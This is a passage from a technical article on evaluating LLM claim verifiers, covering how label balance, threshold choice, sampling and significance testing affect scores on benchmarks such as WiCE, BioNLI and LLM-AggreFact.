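WiCE's test set has 111 supported claims out of 358, so s is 31%. Roy Dipta and Ferraro ran o4-mini on it with the MiniCheck prompt, which states the strict rule, and with the prompt that allows previous knowledge instead (the knowledge prompt below). With the knowledge prompt, o4-mini had a recall of 94.6% on supported claims and 63.6% on unsupported ones, so

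accuracy = 0.31 × 94.6% + 0.69 × 63.6% = 73.2%

With the MiniCheck prompt, the recalls were 82.9% and 85.0%, which gives an accuracy of 84.4%. This is clearly better than the knowledge prompt on this test set. But a reader who used the swapped counts in the same paper would set s to 69% and get accuracies of 85.0% for the knowledge prompt and 83.5% for the MiniCheck prompt, which reverses the ranking even though the verdicts are the same.

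The same reversal would happen on a real collection of claims in which 69% were supported, if the recalls stayed the same. Switching from the MiniCheck prompt to the knowledge prompt raises recall by 11.7 points on supported claims and lowers it by 21.5 points on unsupported ones. The two prompts are therefore equally accurate when the ratio of supported to unsupported claims is 21.5 to 11.7, which means about 65% of claims are supported.

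The effect is larger on BioNLI. QwQ-32B with the knowledge prompt had a recall of 93.9% on supported claims and 50.8% on the rest. Its accuracy is 60% with the correct share of supported claims (22%) and 84% with the exchanged counts. A program that always gave the more common answer would get 78% either way. The exchanged counts therefore place the verifier six points above that program, when it is 18 points below.

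### What a prompt does to the two recalls

These are the supported and unsupported recalls under both prompts, in percent, for verifiers that received no extra questions about the claim:

| Verifier and dataset | Knowledge prompt | MiniCheck prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, WiCE | 94.6 / 63.6 | 82.9 / 85.0 |
| QwQ-32B, WiCE | 91.9 / 54.9 | 82.6 / 78.8 |
| QwQ-32B, BioNLI | 93.9 / 50.8 | 84.9 / 70.2 |
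| Qwen3-32B, BioNLI | 89.9 / 53.1 | 80.1 / 72.5 |
| QwQ-32B, FEVER | 95.4 / 95.9 | 94.2 / 96.6 |

On WiCE and BioNLI, the MiniCheck prompt lowers supported recall by 9 to 12 points and raises unsupported recall by 19 to 24 points. On FEVER, it changes each recall by about a point, probably because a claim that the passage directly contradicts is unsupported under any definition.

The MiniCheck prompt made o4-mini better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, not just more reluctant to accept claims. With the knowledge prompt, the model accepted 95% of WiCE's supported claims and 36% of the unsupported ones. Rejecting some of these accepted claims at random would have lowered supported recall by more than it raised unsupported recall. Switching to the MiniCheck prompt instead raised unsupported recall by nearly twice as much as it lowered supported recall.

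The strict rule is probably the main cause of the difference between the prompts. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested a prompt with neither the rule nor the permission to use previous knowledge. With that prompt, o4-mini's recalls on WiCE were 91.9% and 66.8%, close to those with the knowledge prompt. Adding their rewritten questions narrowed the gap in o4-mini's unsupported recall on WiCE from 21 points to 8, with 74.7% for the knowledge prompt and 83.0% for the MiniCheck prompt.

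### Constant answers as a baseline

A verifier's accuracy means little unless compared with the accuracy of a program that always gives the same answer. This baseline takes seconds to calculate, but researchers can choose the wrong answer for the program to repeat.

Kamoi and colleagues report 33.0% accuracy on WiCE's claims for a "Majority Label" baseline, but with two labels, the majority label must be right at least half the time. The 33.0% comes from always answering "supported" on the development claims. "Supported" is the majority label among the subclaims, and the baseline apparently uses it for the claims too. Always answering "unsupported" would be correct for 67.0% of the development claims and 69.0% of the test claims.

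One reason to use a baseline that always answers "supported" is that it gets an F1 of 49.6 on supported claims, while a baseline that always answers "unsupported" never finds a supported claim and gets zero. For accuracy, though, comparing the other models with the "supported" baseline makes them look much better than they are. Kamoi and colleagues tested nine existing models on WiCE without training them on it. Eight beat 33.0% accuracy, but only two beat 69.0%.

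One of the nine, a RoBERTa model trained on short image captions, had an accuracy of 31.0% and an F1 of 47.3. A program that accepted every claim in the test set would get the same scores.

A verifier can be less accurate than a constant answer and still be useful. T5-3B, trained on two datasets with short passages, had an accuracy of 61.7% and an F1 of 48.3. The only counts that fit both figures are 64 correct out of 111 supported claims and 157 correct out of 247 unsupported ones. The model's balanced accuracy is therefore 60.6%, compared with 50% for either constant answer. It could tell supported from unsupported claims to some extent, but it accepted too many claims for a test set in which most are unsupported.

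The same thing can happen with more than two labels. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a fact-checking system on 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Of these claims, 66 are refuted, so always answering "refuted" would get 66% right, slightly more than the system's 65.0%. The system's balanced accuracy, the mean of its recalls on the four labels, was 57.6%, compared with 25% for a constant answer. But this figure is rough, because the two rarest labels have only seven and six claims, and getting one more claim right or wrong in the smallest group moves balanced accuracy by 4.2 points.

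A verifier is more accurate than a program that always answers "unsupported" if and only if more than half of its "supported" verdicts are correct, meaning their precision is above 50%. The two give different answers only on the claims the verifier calls "supported", and each of those verdicts adds a correct answer if the claim is supported and removes one if it isn't.

### Precision and the share of supported claims

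On BioNLI, QwQ-32B correctly labels 93.9% of supported claims and 50.8% of the rest. With 22% of the claims supported, only 35% of its "supported" verdicts are correct. If 78% of the claims were supported, the same recalls would make 87% of those verdicts correct. A benchmark therefore doesn't show how far to trust a "supported" verdict on a set of claims with a different label balance.

This matters most when one label is rare. Suppose an editor runs o4-mini over 1,000 citations, of which 50 don't support their sentence, and its recall on each label is the same as on WiCE. With the MiniCheck prompt, the verifier would flag about 43 of the 50 bad citations, along with 163 good ones, so about one flag in five would be right. With the knowledge prompt, it would flag 32 bad citations and 51 good ones. About two flags in five would then be right, so the editor would spend less time checking good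 citations, but the verifier would miss 18 bad ones instead of 7.

There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because WiCE leaves out many of the claims that are easiest to support. But even with a supported recall of 95%, the verifier would wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 supported claims here, about as many as it would flag correctly.

### Macro F1 and the Matthews correlation

F1, the score that combines precision and recall, can also be calculated from counts. For one of two labels it is

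F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

where "correct" is the number of items with that label that the verifier gets right, and "errors" is the number of wrong verdicts on the whole test set. Macro F1 is the F1 for each label, averaged with equal weight.

A verifier that accepts 90 of 100 supported claims and rejects 210 of 300 unsupported ones makes 100 errors. Its F1 is 180 / 280 = 0.64 for supported claims and 420 / 520 = 0.81 for unsupported ones, so its macro F1 is 0.73. F1 on supported claims alone ignores correct rejections. With three or more labels, each label's F1 includes only the errors that involve that label.

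The Matthews correlation measures how closely the verdicts follow the labels. It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the labels, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. For two labels it is

(correct acceptances × correct rejections − wrong acceptances × wrong rejections) / √(supported claims × unsupported claims × acceptances × rejections)

The verifier above accepts 180 claims in total and rejects 220, so its correlation is

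(90 × 210 − 90 × 10) / √(100 × 300 × 180 × 220) = 0.52

For a constant answer the formula divides by zero, and the usual convention is to set the result to 0. Another way to write it shows how label balance comes in:

(supported recall + unsupported recall − 1) × √(s(1 − s) / (q(1 − q)))

Here q is the share of claims the verifier accepts. The first factor depends only on the recalls, but the square root also depends on s.

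The next table shows five scores calculated from o4-mini's recalls on WiCE, at three shares of supported claims. The first figure in each cell is for the knowledge prompt and the second is for the MiniCheck prompt. All scores except the correlation are percentages.

| Score | 31% supported | 69% supported | 90% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1 / 84.0 | 79.1 / 84.0 | 79.1 / 84.0 |
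| Accuracy | 73.2 / 84.4 | 85.0 / 83.5 | 91.5 / 83.1 |
| Precision of "supported" | 53.8 / 71.3 | 85.2 / 92.5 | 95.9 / 98.0 |
| Macro F1 | 72.6 / 82.5 | 81.0 / 81.8 | 77.6 / 70.0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

Balanced accuracy is the only one of the five scores that stays the same as the label balance changes. At 69%, macro F1 and the Matthews correlation still rank the MiniCheck prompt higher, while accuracy already ranks the knowledge prompt higher. At 90%, all three rank the knowledge prompt higher, so macro F1 and the Matthews correlation are less sensitive to label balance than accuracy but still depend on it. Balanced accuracy is independent of label balance only if the difficulty of the claims under each label stays the same, and a larger share of partially supported claims would change that difficulty.

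Macro F1 is common in benchmarks with three labels, where it can disagree with accuracy. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested three small language models on 2,035 claims from SciFact and CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research. Two of the models compare as follows:

| | Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,035 | 0.811 | 0.808 |
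| Macro F1 | 2,035 | 0.720 | 0.794 |
| F1, supported | 858 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| F1, refuted | 152 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| F1, not enough evidence | 1,025 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama got seven more claims right than Qwen3, but Qwen3's macro F1 is more than seven points higher because it found 80% of the refuted claims and Llama found only 39%. Refuted claims make up 7.5% of the data but count for a third of the macro F1. A verifier that always answered "not enough evidence" would have an accuracy of 50.4% and a macro F1 of only 0.22.

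The study uses macro F1 as its main score and describes accuracy as misleading here. That is reasonable if finding contradictions matters as much as finding support. But Llama scores higher than Qwen3 for a user who only wants to know whether the evidence supports a claim. If refuted claims and those without enough evidence both count as unsupported, Llama wrongly accepted 97 of the 1,177 unsupported claims, while Qwen3 accepted 37. However, Llama recognised 74% of the supported claims and Qwen3 63%. Llama's balanced accuracy on these two labels is therefore about 83%, against 80% for Qwen3, and its macro F1 is also higher. Qwen3 leads with three labels because it is better at separating refuted claims from the rest, which this user doesn't need.

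Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine models on four datasets and reported that accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when labels are very uneven. On SciFact, SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition, had an accuracy of 70.2% and a macro F1 of 70.0%, while the winner, AIC CTU, had 56.6% and 48.2%. On climate claims with Wikipedia evidence, AIC CTU was slightly ahead on accuracy, with about 45% against 44.6%. The order of the two systems depends on both the dataset and the score.

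### LLM-AggreFact

A benchmark that combines several datasets contains several label balances. *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which originally combined ten test sets under a shared yes-or-no labeling scheme. Most of its claims are sentences that language models wrote in summaries or answers. WiCE is the only set with claims written by people.

| Test set | Source of the claims | Claims | Unsupported |
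|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
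| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 69% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from chatbot answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |

Always answering "supported" would be 90% accurate on the first set and 23% accurate on the last. The benchmark instead calculates balanced accuracy for each set and averages the ten results with equal weight. One claim in WiCE therefore affects the average about as much as ten in ExpertQA.

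In the original 2024 results, GPT-4 had the highest average score, 75.3%. MiniCheck-FT5, a specialised verifier with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% at less than 1/400 of GPT-4's cost, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 74.1%. GPT-4's score ranged from 59.2% on ExpertQA to 87.8% on REVEAL.

The benchmark later added RAGTruth, a set of claims that models wrote from given documents. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reported an average of 76.9% for GPT-4-turbo and 76.7% for Bespoke-7B, a newer specialised verifier, on the development data. All of these models are now old, so the figures help explain the score but are weak evidence of what current verifiers can do. The benchmark's makers also maintain a public leaderboard.

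How datasets are grouped in an average can decide a close ranking. Godbole and Jia counted RAGTruth's four parts as separate datasets, for a total of 14. On those four parts, GPT-4-turbo averaged 80.8% and Bespoke-7B averaged 78.5%. If the mean of the four parts counts as a single dataset instead, Bespoke-7B moves ahead overall, 76.2% to 75.8%.

### Equal balanced accuracy, opposite errors

Godbole and Jia's main objection is that balanced accuracy can hide opposite kinds of error. Their clearest example is ExpertQA:

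| | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported recall | 68.5% | 53.2% |
| Unsupported recall | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.8% | 60.0% |

GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B have almost equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4-turbo is better at recognising supported claims and Bespoke-7B is better at catching unsupported ones. On 7 of the 14 datasets, each verifier's recall for supported claims differed from its recall for unsupported claims by more than 20 points.

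The two verifiers also disagreed about individual claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both rejected by the number that at least one rejected. On five datasets the result was below 50%, so someone reading the rejected claims to learn what a language model gets wrong would see quite different examples depending on the verifier.

The error trade-off matters when a verifier's verdicts serve to estimate how often a language model makes unsupported claims. The estimate is simply the share of claims that the verifier rejects:

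estimated unsupported share = s × (1 − supported recall) + (1 − s) × unsupported recall

About 22% of the ExpertQA development claims are unsupported. Based on the recalls in the table, GPT-4-turbo would label 36% of the claims as unsupported and Bespoke-7B would label 51%. A verifier estimates this share correctly only when it wrongly rejects as many claims as it wrongly accepts, which balanced accuracy does not measure.

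GPT-4-turbo and a smaller verifier, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, had nearly the same balanced accuracy on the interview summaries (68.5% and 68.8%), but they differed widely on how many of one summarising model's claims were unsupported. People judged the share to be 19.2%, while GPT-4-turbo estimated 6.3% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 31.4%. A developer using GPT-4-turbo might conclude that the model hardly needs improvement, while one using MiniCheck-RoBERTa would think that almost a third of its claims were unsupported.

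Godbole and Jia recommend publishing both recalls and checking a verifier on labelled examples from the field where it will be used. Balanced accuracy is still a sensible first comparison when labels are uneven, and they don't propose giving it up. Anyone who has the two recalls can calculate accuracy, precision or the estimated unsupported share for another label balance. But the recalls depend on the setup. For example, Bespoke-7B accepted fewer claims when it read long passages in chunks.

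### Choosing a threshold

Some of these opposite errors come from the point at which a verifier switches from rejecting to accepting. Many specialised verifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. A claim that scores 0.6 is labelled supported if the threshold is 0.5, but unsupported if it is 0.7. Raising the threshold never raises supported recall and never lowers unsupported recall. A language model that returns only a word has no threshold to adjust, so its user has to change the prompt and measure the effect.

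*MiniCheck* reports results with a fixed threshold, usually 0.5, and with a threshold chosen separately for each dataset on its validation data. Choosing the threshold for each dataset raised the average for SummaC-CV, a 2022 verifier that scores a claim against each paragraph and combines the scores, from 62.1% to 71.3%. The average for MiniCheck-FT5 rose only from 74.7% to 75.1%. On FactCheck-GPT, SummaC-CV's scores contained useful information, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for them, and changing it raised the result from 53.4%, barely better than guessing, to 74.3%.

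The fairer score depends on how the verifier will be used. Someone with a few hundred labelled claims from their own documents can choose a threshold, so the higher, tuned score is closer to what they can expect. The lower, untuned score is more relevant to someone who has to use a verifier on new material without labels. Tang and colleagues gave this reason for using fixed thresholds in their main results. Comparing one verifier's tuned score with another's untuned score would be unfair, since tuning can change a score by more than the verifiers differ.

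The data for choosing a threshold must include every label. The hybrid retrieval study tested an older type of verifier, which gives each sentence a probability of supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The researchers added up the weighted support and contradiction scores, then rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. They chose a threshold of 0.52 on 166 claims that were all either supported or refuted. The verifier then answers "not enough evidence" only if the support total falls between 0.48 and 0.52. On the full benchmark, where half the claims have that label, the verifier correctly identified 5% of those claims. In many of its errors, over 90% of the probability was on "neither", which the rule ignores.

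The goal of the tuning matters as well. Godbole and Jia tuned Bespoke-7B's threshold on claims from one language model and then used it to estimate the unsupported share for five others. The table shows the average error of these estimates in percentage points:

| Part of RAGTruth | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the true share | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
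| Recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Web questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions (Yelp) | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made every estimate of the unsupported share worse, probably because most claims are supported. If a verifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that gives the highest balanced accuracy equals the share of supported claims. When 90% of claims are supported, the verifier would reject any claim with less than a 90% chance of being supported. This catches more of the rare unsupported claims but also rejects many supported ones, which makes the estimated unsupported share too high.

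Godbole and Jia also tried correcting the estimate afterwards with the verifier's known recalls, without changing the threshold. If x is the share of claims it rejects, the corrected share is

(x − (1 − supported recall)) / (supported recall + unsupported recall − 1)

The correction would be exact if the recalls were the same for every language model. In practice, it lowered the average error on one part of RAGTruth and raised it on the other three. It did especially badly when the recalls were measured on GPT-3.5-turbo's output, which had the fewest unsupported claims and so gave few examples for estimating recall on them.

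For decisions about single claims, the harm done by each type of error should determine the threshold. Let A be the harm from accepting an unsupported claim and R the harm from rejecting a supported one. If a claim has probability c of being supported, the average harm is (1 − c) × A from accepting it and c × R from rejecting it. Accepting does less harm on average when c is greater than A / (A + R). If a wrong dosage in a medical answer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary check, the threshold should be 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. This only works if about 80% of claims with a score of 0.8 are supported, which the user can check by grouping labelled claims by score and counting the supported ones in each group.

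## Drawing a balanced subset and judging small differences

When a benchmark is too large to run a verifier on all of it, researchers often draw a smaller set with equal numbers of each label. Roy Dipta and Ferraro did this for o4-mini, which they tested twice with each combination of three prompts and three ways of using questions. They used BioNLI-300, a random subset with 150 supported and 150 unsupported claims, which required 5,400 verdicts. Their full BioNLI set of 5,073 claims would have required more than 91,000.

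### What equal labels gain and lose

With two equally common labels, a constant answer scores 50% and plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which trains small language models to search for evidence before giving a verdict, used the same number of claims for each label in all five of its test sets to avoid bias from uneven labels. It took 300 claims per label from FEVER and 237 per label from SciFact. SciFact's training and development splits contain exactly 237 refuted claims, the rarest label, so balancing apparently meant leaving out 398 of the 1,109 claims in those splits.

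Balanced accuracy already corrects for uneven labels, so there is no need to discard claims to even them out. Drawing equal numbers of each label makes more sense when the budget fixes the total number of claims. Suppose a verifier has 75% recall on both labels. With 150 claims per label, its balanced accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the score on a random sample typically differs from the score on the whole benchmark by about that much. With BioNLI's natural mix of 66 supported and 234 unsupported claims, the standard error is 3.0 points.

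Balancing the labels doesn't remove other kinds of bias. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to select the clearer claims from HOVER, a set of claims that need evidence from several Wikipedia pages. This filtering probably favours GPT-4o, which is also one of the models they compare.

### Why the subset gives lower scores

QwQ-32B, without questions, did worse on BioNLI-300 than on the full set with the same prompt:

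| Prompt and set | Supported recall | Unsupported recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge prompt, full set | 93.9% | 50.8% | 72.3% |
| Knowledge prompt, BioNLI-300 | 92.4% | 44.4% | 68.4% |
| MiniCheck prompt, full set | 84.9% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| MiniCheck prompt, BioNLI-300 | 82.7% | 64.0% | 73.3% |

Label balance doesn't affect balanced accuracy, so it can't explain this. Sampling noise can. With r and u as the recalls on supported and unsupported claims, and n and m as the numbers of claims with each label, the standard error of balanced accuracy is

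½ × √( r(1 − r)/n + u(1 − u)/m )

For the knowledge prompt, the full-set recalls and 150 claims per label give

½ × √( 0.939 × 0.061/150 + 0.508 × 0.492/150 ) = 2.3 points

The gap of 3.9 points is therefore about 1.7 standard errors. A random sample would miss by at least this much, in either direction, about one time in twelve, which is fairly unlucky but not surprising.

QwQ-32B scored 2.6 to 4.6 points lower on the subset in all nine combinations of prompt and questions. These nine drops are not independent evidence of a real difference, because they all come from the same 300 claims. If the draw happened to include harder claims, all nine scores would fall. Most of the drop is in unsupported recall, so BioNLI-300 may contain fewer of the easy alterations than the full set. Counting its claims by type would show whether it does.

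### Rare alterations in a small sample

The next table shows the average makeup of a random draw of 150 unsupported claims from BioNLI's test set, and two ways to set the number of each type in advance. "Replaced entity" combines entities taken from the abstract and from elsewhere.

| Alteration | Test set | Random draw | Equal groups | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 4,000 | 84 | 25 | 65 |
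| Replaced entity | 1,539 | 32 | 25 | 19 |
| Negated verb | 810 | 17 | 25 | 29 |
| Reversed direction | 340 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| Swapped number | 314 | 7 | 25 | 13 |
| Machine-generated | 123 | 3 | 25 | 6 |

A random draw would contain very few claims of the types that Bastan and colleagues found hardest. With only seven reversed-direction claims, a single verdict changes recall on that type by 14 points. About 64% of such draws would contain no freely generated claims.

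Stratified sampling divides the claims into groups and draws a set number from each. The score then needs reweighting, because the sample no longer has the same mix of groups as the benchmark. If W is a group's share of the benchmark's unsupported claims and r is the verifier's recall on that group, the overall recall is the sum of W × r over the groups.

With 25 claims from each group and BioLinkBERT's published recalls, the plain average over the sample would be about 80%, while the weighted average is 93%, the same as on the full test set. An unweighted score from a stratified sample is therefore not comparable with one from a random sample. Drawing equal numbers of each label is a form of stratified sampling, so anyone who wants the plain accuracy on the original benchmark has to weight the two recalls in the same way.

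Equal groups can make the overall recall less precise. Its squared standard error is the sum of W² × r(1 − r)/n over the groups, where n is now the number of claims drawn from a group. For BioLinkBERT, the standard error is 2.1 points with either a random draw or equal groups, because the model catches nearly all swaps and 25 are enough to estimate its recall on them. For a verifier with 70% recall on every type, equal groups raise the standard error from 3.7 points to 5.6, because recall on 4,000 swaps is estimated from only 25.

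Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper, minimizes the overall standard error by giving each group a number of claims proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For BioLinkBERT, this gives the last column of the table and a standard error of 1.7 points. But the best allocation differs between verifiers and depends on recalls that are unknown before the test. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found that Neyman allocation could do worse than simple random sampling when it relied on poor predictions of a model's results.

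For a benchmark that will test many verifiers, drawing the same number of claims from each type of alteration is probably better if the main goal is to learn which alterations a verifier misses. If the overall score matters more, the builder can draw claims from each type in proportion to its size. In both cases, the builder should publish each claim's type and weight.

### Several claims from one abstract

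The standard errors so far assume that the claims are independent draws. But in BioNLI's test set, each abstract comes with its real conclusion and an average of 3.6 altered versions, so a verifier that misreads the abstract may get several of them wrong at once. In a set without the entity tags, a duplicate swap adds no information.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that accounts for correlation between items from the same source. It adds a term for every pair of such items, which is positive when the verifier gets both right or both wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points instead of 0.44. If every source has k items and the results within a source have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With 3.6 altered claims per abstract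 and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.5.

Resampling whole abstracts gives the same kind of correction and works for any score:

1. Group all claims by abstract.
2. Draw as many abstracts as the benchmark has, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score on all the claims that come with the drawn abstracts.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is a 95% confidence interval.

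Pavlíček and colleagues used this method for their fact-checking system. Many of their 100 FEVER claims were variants of one another, and the set formed only 43 families, so the researchers resampled families instead of individual claims. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of a question.

The problem mostly affects large sets. A random draw of 150 unsupported BioNLI claims would contain only about four pairs of claims that share an abstract. Drawing whole abstracts until the subset had 300 claims would yield about 66 abstracts. That allows scoring by group, but the overall score would be less precise than with 300 claims from 300 abstracts.

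### Comparing two verifiers on the same claims

When two verifiers judge the same claims, only the claims on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference in accuracy. McNemar's test uses just these. If verifier A alone is right on b claims and verifier B alone on c, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally accurate verifiers would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

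With the knowledge prompt, Roy Dipta and Ferraro's rewritten questions raised o4-mini's balanced accuracy on BioNLI-300 by 4.7 points, or 14 claims. If the questions corrected 29 verdicts and introduced 15 errors, McNemar's statistic would be 14²/44 = 4.5, which is significant. If they corrected 44 and introduced 30, it would be 14²/74 = 2.6, which is not. Both cases produce the same gain, so the published scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it is significant.

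The formula is unreliable with fewer than 20 disagreements. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the mid-p version of the test in that case. This version treats each disagreement as a fair coin flip and calculates the probability directly, but counts only half the probability of the observed split. A two-point gain on 300 claims is six claims, and even with this version, that is significant only if the verifiers disagree on eight claims or fewer.

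McNemar's test also assumes independent claims. A version by Durkalski and colleagues takes the difference between b and c within each source and divides it by the number of claims from that source. It then compares the square of the sum of these values with the sum of their squares. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used this version to compare patients' answers with their relatives', because each pair had answered several questions. For BioNLI, the sources would be abstracts.

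McNemar's test compares the plain accuracy of two verifiers, even on a set with uneven labels. To compare their balanced accuracy, a researcher can repeatedly resample whole abstracts and calculate the difference between the verifiers each time. The Python library *evalci* (2026) is built for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

### Gains of two to five points

Readers rarely have the verdicts on individual claims, but they can still roughly judge whether a gain is significant from the standard error of one model's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that across many benchmarks this was about as large as the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions. A gain therefore needs to be about twice one model's standard error to be significant.

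Roy Dipta and Ferraro summarise their improvement as 2–5%. The table shows how much the rewritten questions raised balanced accuracy, in points, with the smallest significant gain by Wang's rule in brackets:

| Test set and verifier | Knowledge prompt | MiniCheck prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, full set, QwQ-32B | 5.4 (1.0) | 0.7 (1.3) |
| BioNLI-300, QwQ-32B | 6.6 (4.5) | 1.8 (4.9) |
| BioNLI-300, o4-mini | 4.7 (4.8) | 0.3 (4.9) |
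| WiCE, QwQ-32B | 3.0 (4.0) | 1.6 (4.4) |
| WiCE, o4-mini | 4.0 (3.7) | 0.8 (4.2) |

The questions clearly helped QwQ-32B on BioNLI with the knowledge prompt. On the full set, that gain would remain significant even if related claims made the standard error 1.5 times larger. With the MiniCheck prompt, none of the gains reaches the threshold. All ten are positive, which is some evidence that the questions help, but they share claims and models, so they are not ten independent confirmations.

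The thresholds may be somewhat too high. Wang expects smaller errors when the two models are similar, and here each model is compared with itself with extra questions. Some of the borderline gains might therefore be significant under a paired test on the original verdicts.

*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, from April 2026, also reports results on BioNLI-300, without error bars. It describes the set only as a 300-example subset, but it is probably the same one. Its own system has a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, ahead of GPT-5 mini with web search at 66.9% and MiniCheck at 61.35%. Differences at this level must be about five points to be significant, so the lead over MiniCheck is significant, but the lead over GPT-5 mini, about five claims, is not. The F1 scores have a standard error of about three points, so by the same rule the 4.7-point loss from turning off the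 search could be noise, but the 14.6-point loss from replacing the final judge with a majority vote is too large to be. A single run on 150 claims per label can't produce a balanced accuracy of 66.9%, so the scores may be averages over several runs, or the labels may not be exactly equal.

Reusing a subset lets researchers compare verifiers claim by claim if each study publishes its verdicts. But every study that reuses the subset also has the same sampling error.

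### Repeated runs measure something else

The "±" figures in Roy Dipta and Ferraro's tables are standard deviations over two or three runs on the same claims. They measure how much a model's results vary between runs, not how much its score would change with different claims. With the MiniCheck prompt and no questions, o4-mini scored 74.33 ± 0.00 on BioNLI-300, but the standard error from the choice of claims is 2.5 points.

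Wang's equation expresses total variance as the sum of the variance from the choice of questions and the variance from the model's answers. More runs reduce only the second. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Answer noise is still worth measuring. Pavlíček and colleagues sent a model identical requests for 293 claims twice, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and 20 verdicts changed. Eleven of these changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the number of correct verdicts on each of the three datasets changed by only one.

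Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. Comparing two verifiers that each give one verdict per claim takes roughly 7.85 × d/g² claims, where d is the share of claims on which exactly one verifier is right and g is the gain to detect. That many claims gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size g at the 5% significance level. If d is 15%, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes about 470 independent claims, three points about 1,300 and two points about 2,900. With 300 claims, a test can reliably detect only gains of about six points or more.

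## Testing whether longer evidence makes verification harder

Comparing scores on benchmarks with short and long passages is a poor test of whether length makes verification harder. Roy Dipta and Ferraro used three sets, of which BioNLI has the shortest passages, averaging 187 words. Balanced accuracy on the full BioNLI set ranged from 71% to 78% across their prompts and models. FEVER's passages average 305 words, and every score is about 95%. WiCE's average 1,316 words, and scores range from 73% to 85%. Length is unlikely to explain why scores rise by about 20 points with 118 extra words, then fall by 10 to 20 points with another thousand. The way each benchmark's makers produced the unsupported claims is a much more likely cause.

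LLM-AggreFact, the collection of ten test sets from *MiniCheck*, allows a slightly fairer comparison, because GPT-4 judged all ten with the same prompt. These are its 2024 scores, in order of passage length:

| Test set | Average passage length | GPT-4, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FactCheck-GPT | 100 | 79.9% |
| REVEAL | 103 | 87.8% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 370 | 76.5% |
| LFQA | 380 | 83.1% |
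| ExpertQA | 506 | 59.2% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 563 | 66.7% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 915 | 79.9% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 922 | 71.4% |
| WiCE | 1,683 | 80.4% |
| ClaimVerify | 1,841 | 67.6% |

The rank correlation between evidence length and score is −0.35. It would be −1 if every longer set had a lower score, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. With only ten sets, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time.

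The correlation also depends almost entirely on FactCheck-GPT and REVEAL, the two sets with the shortest passages. Without them, it is −0.07. They also have the shortest claims in the collection, at 11 to 13 words, so the high scores on them may have little to do with the passages. Among the sets with the longest passages, WiCE and ClaimVerify are similar in passage length, but GPT-4's scores on them are 13 points apart.

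### Four meanings of length

A "long" passage can be difficult for several reasons, and benchmarks rarely separate them.

The most obvious is the total amount of text, which in WiCE averages about 120 sentences.

Another measure is the number of sentences that a verdict depends on, which can stay the same even if the page doubles in length. In WiCE, this averages 3.1 for claims with at least partial support. The average is higher for fully supported claims (3.4) than for partially supported ones (2.9) because the annotators had more to mark. In FEVER, only 17% of claims needed more than one sentence.

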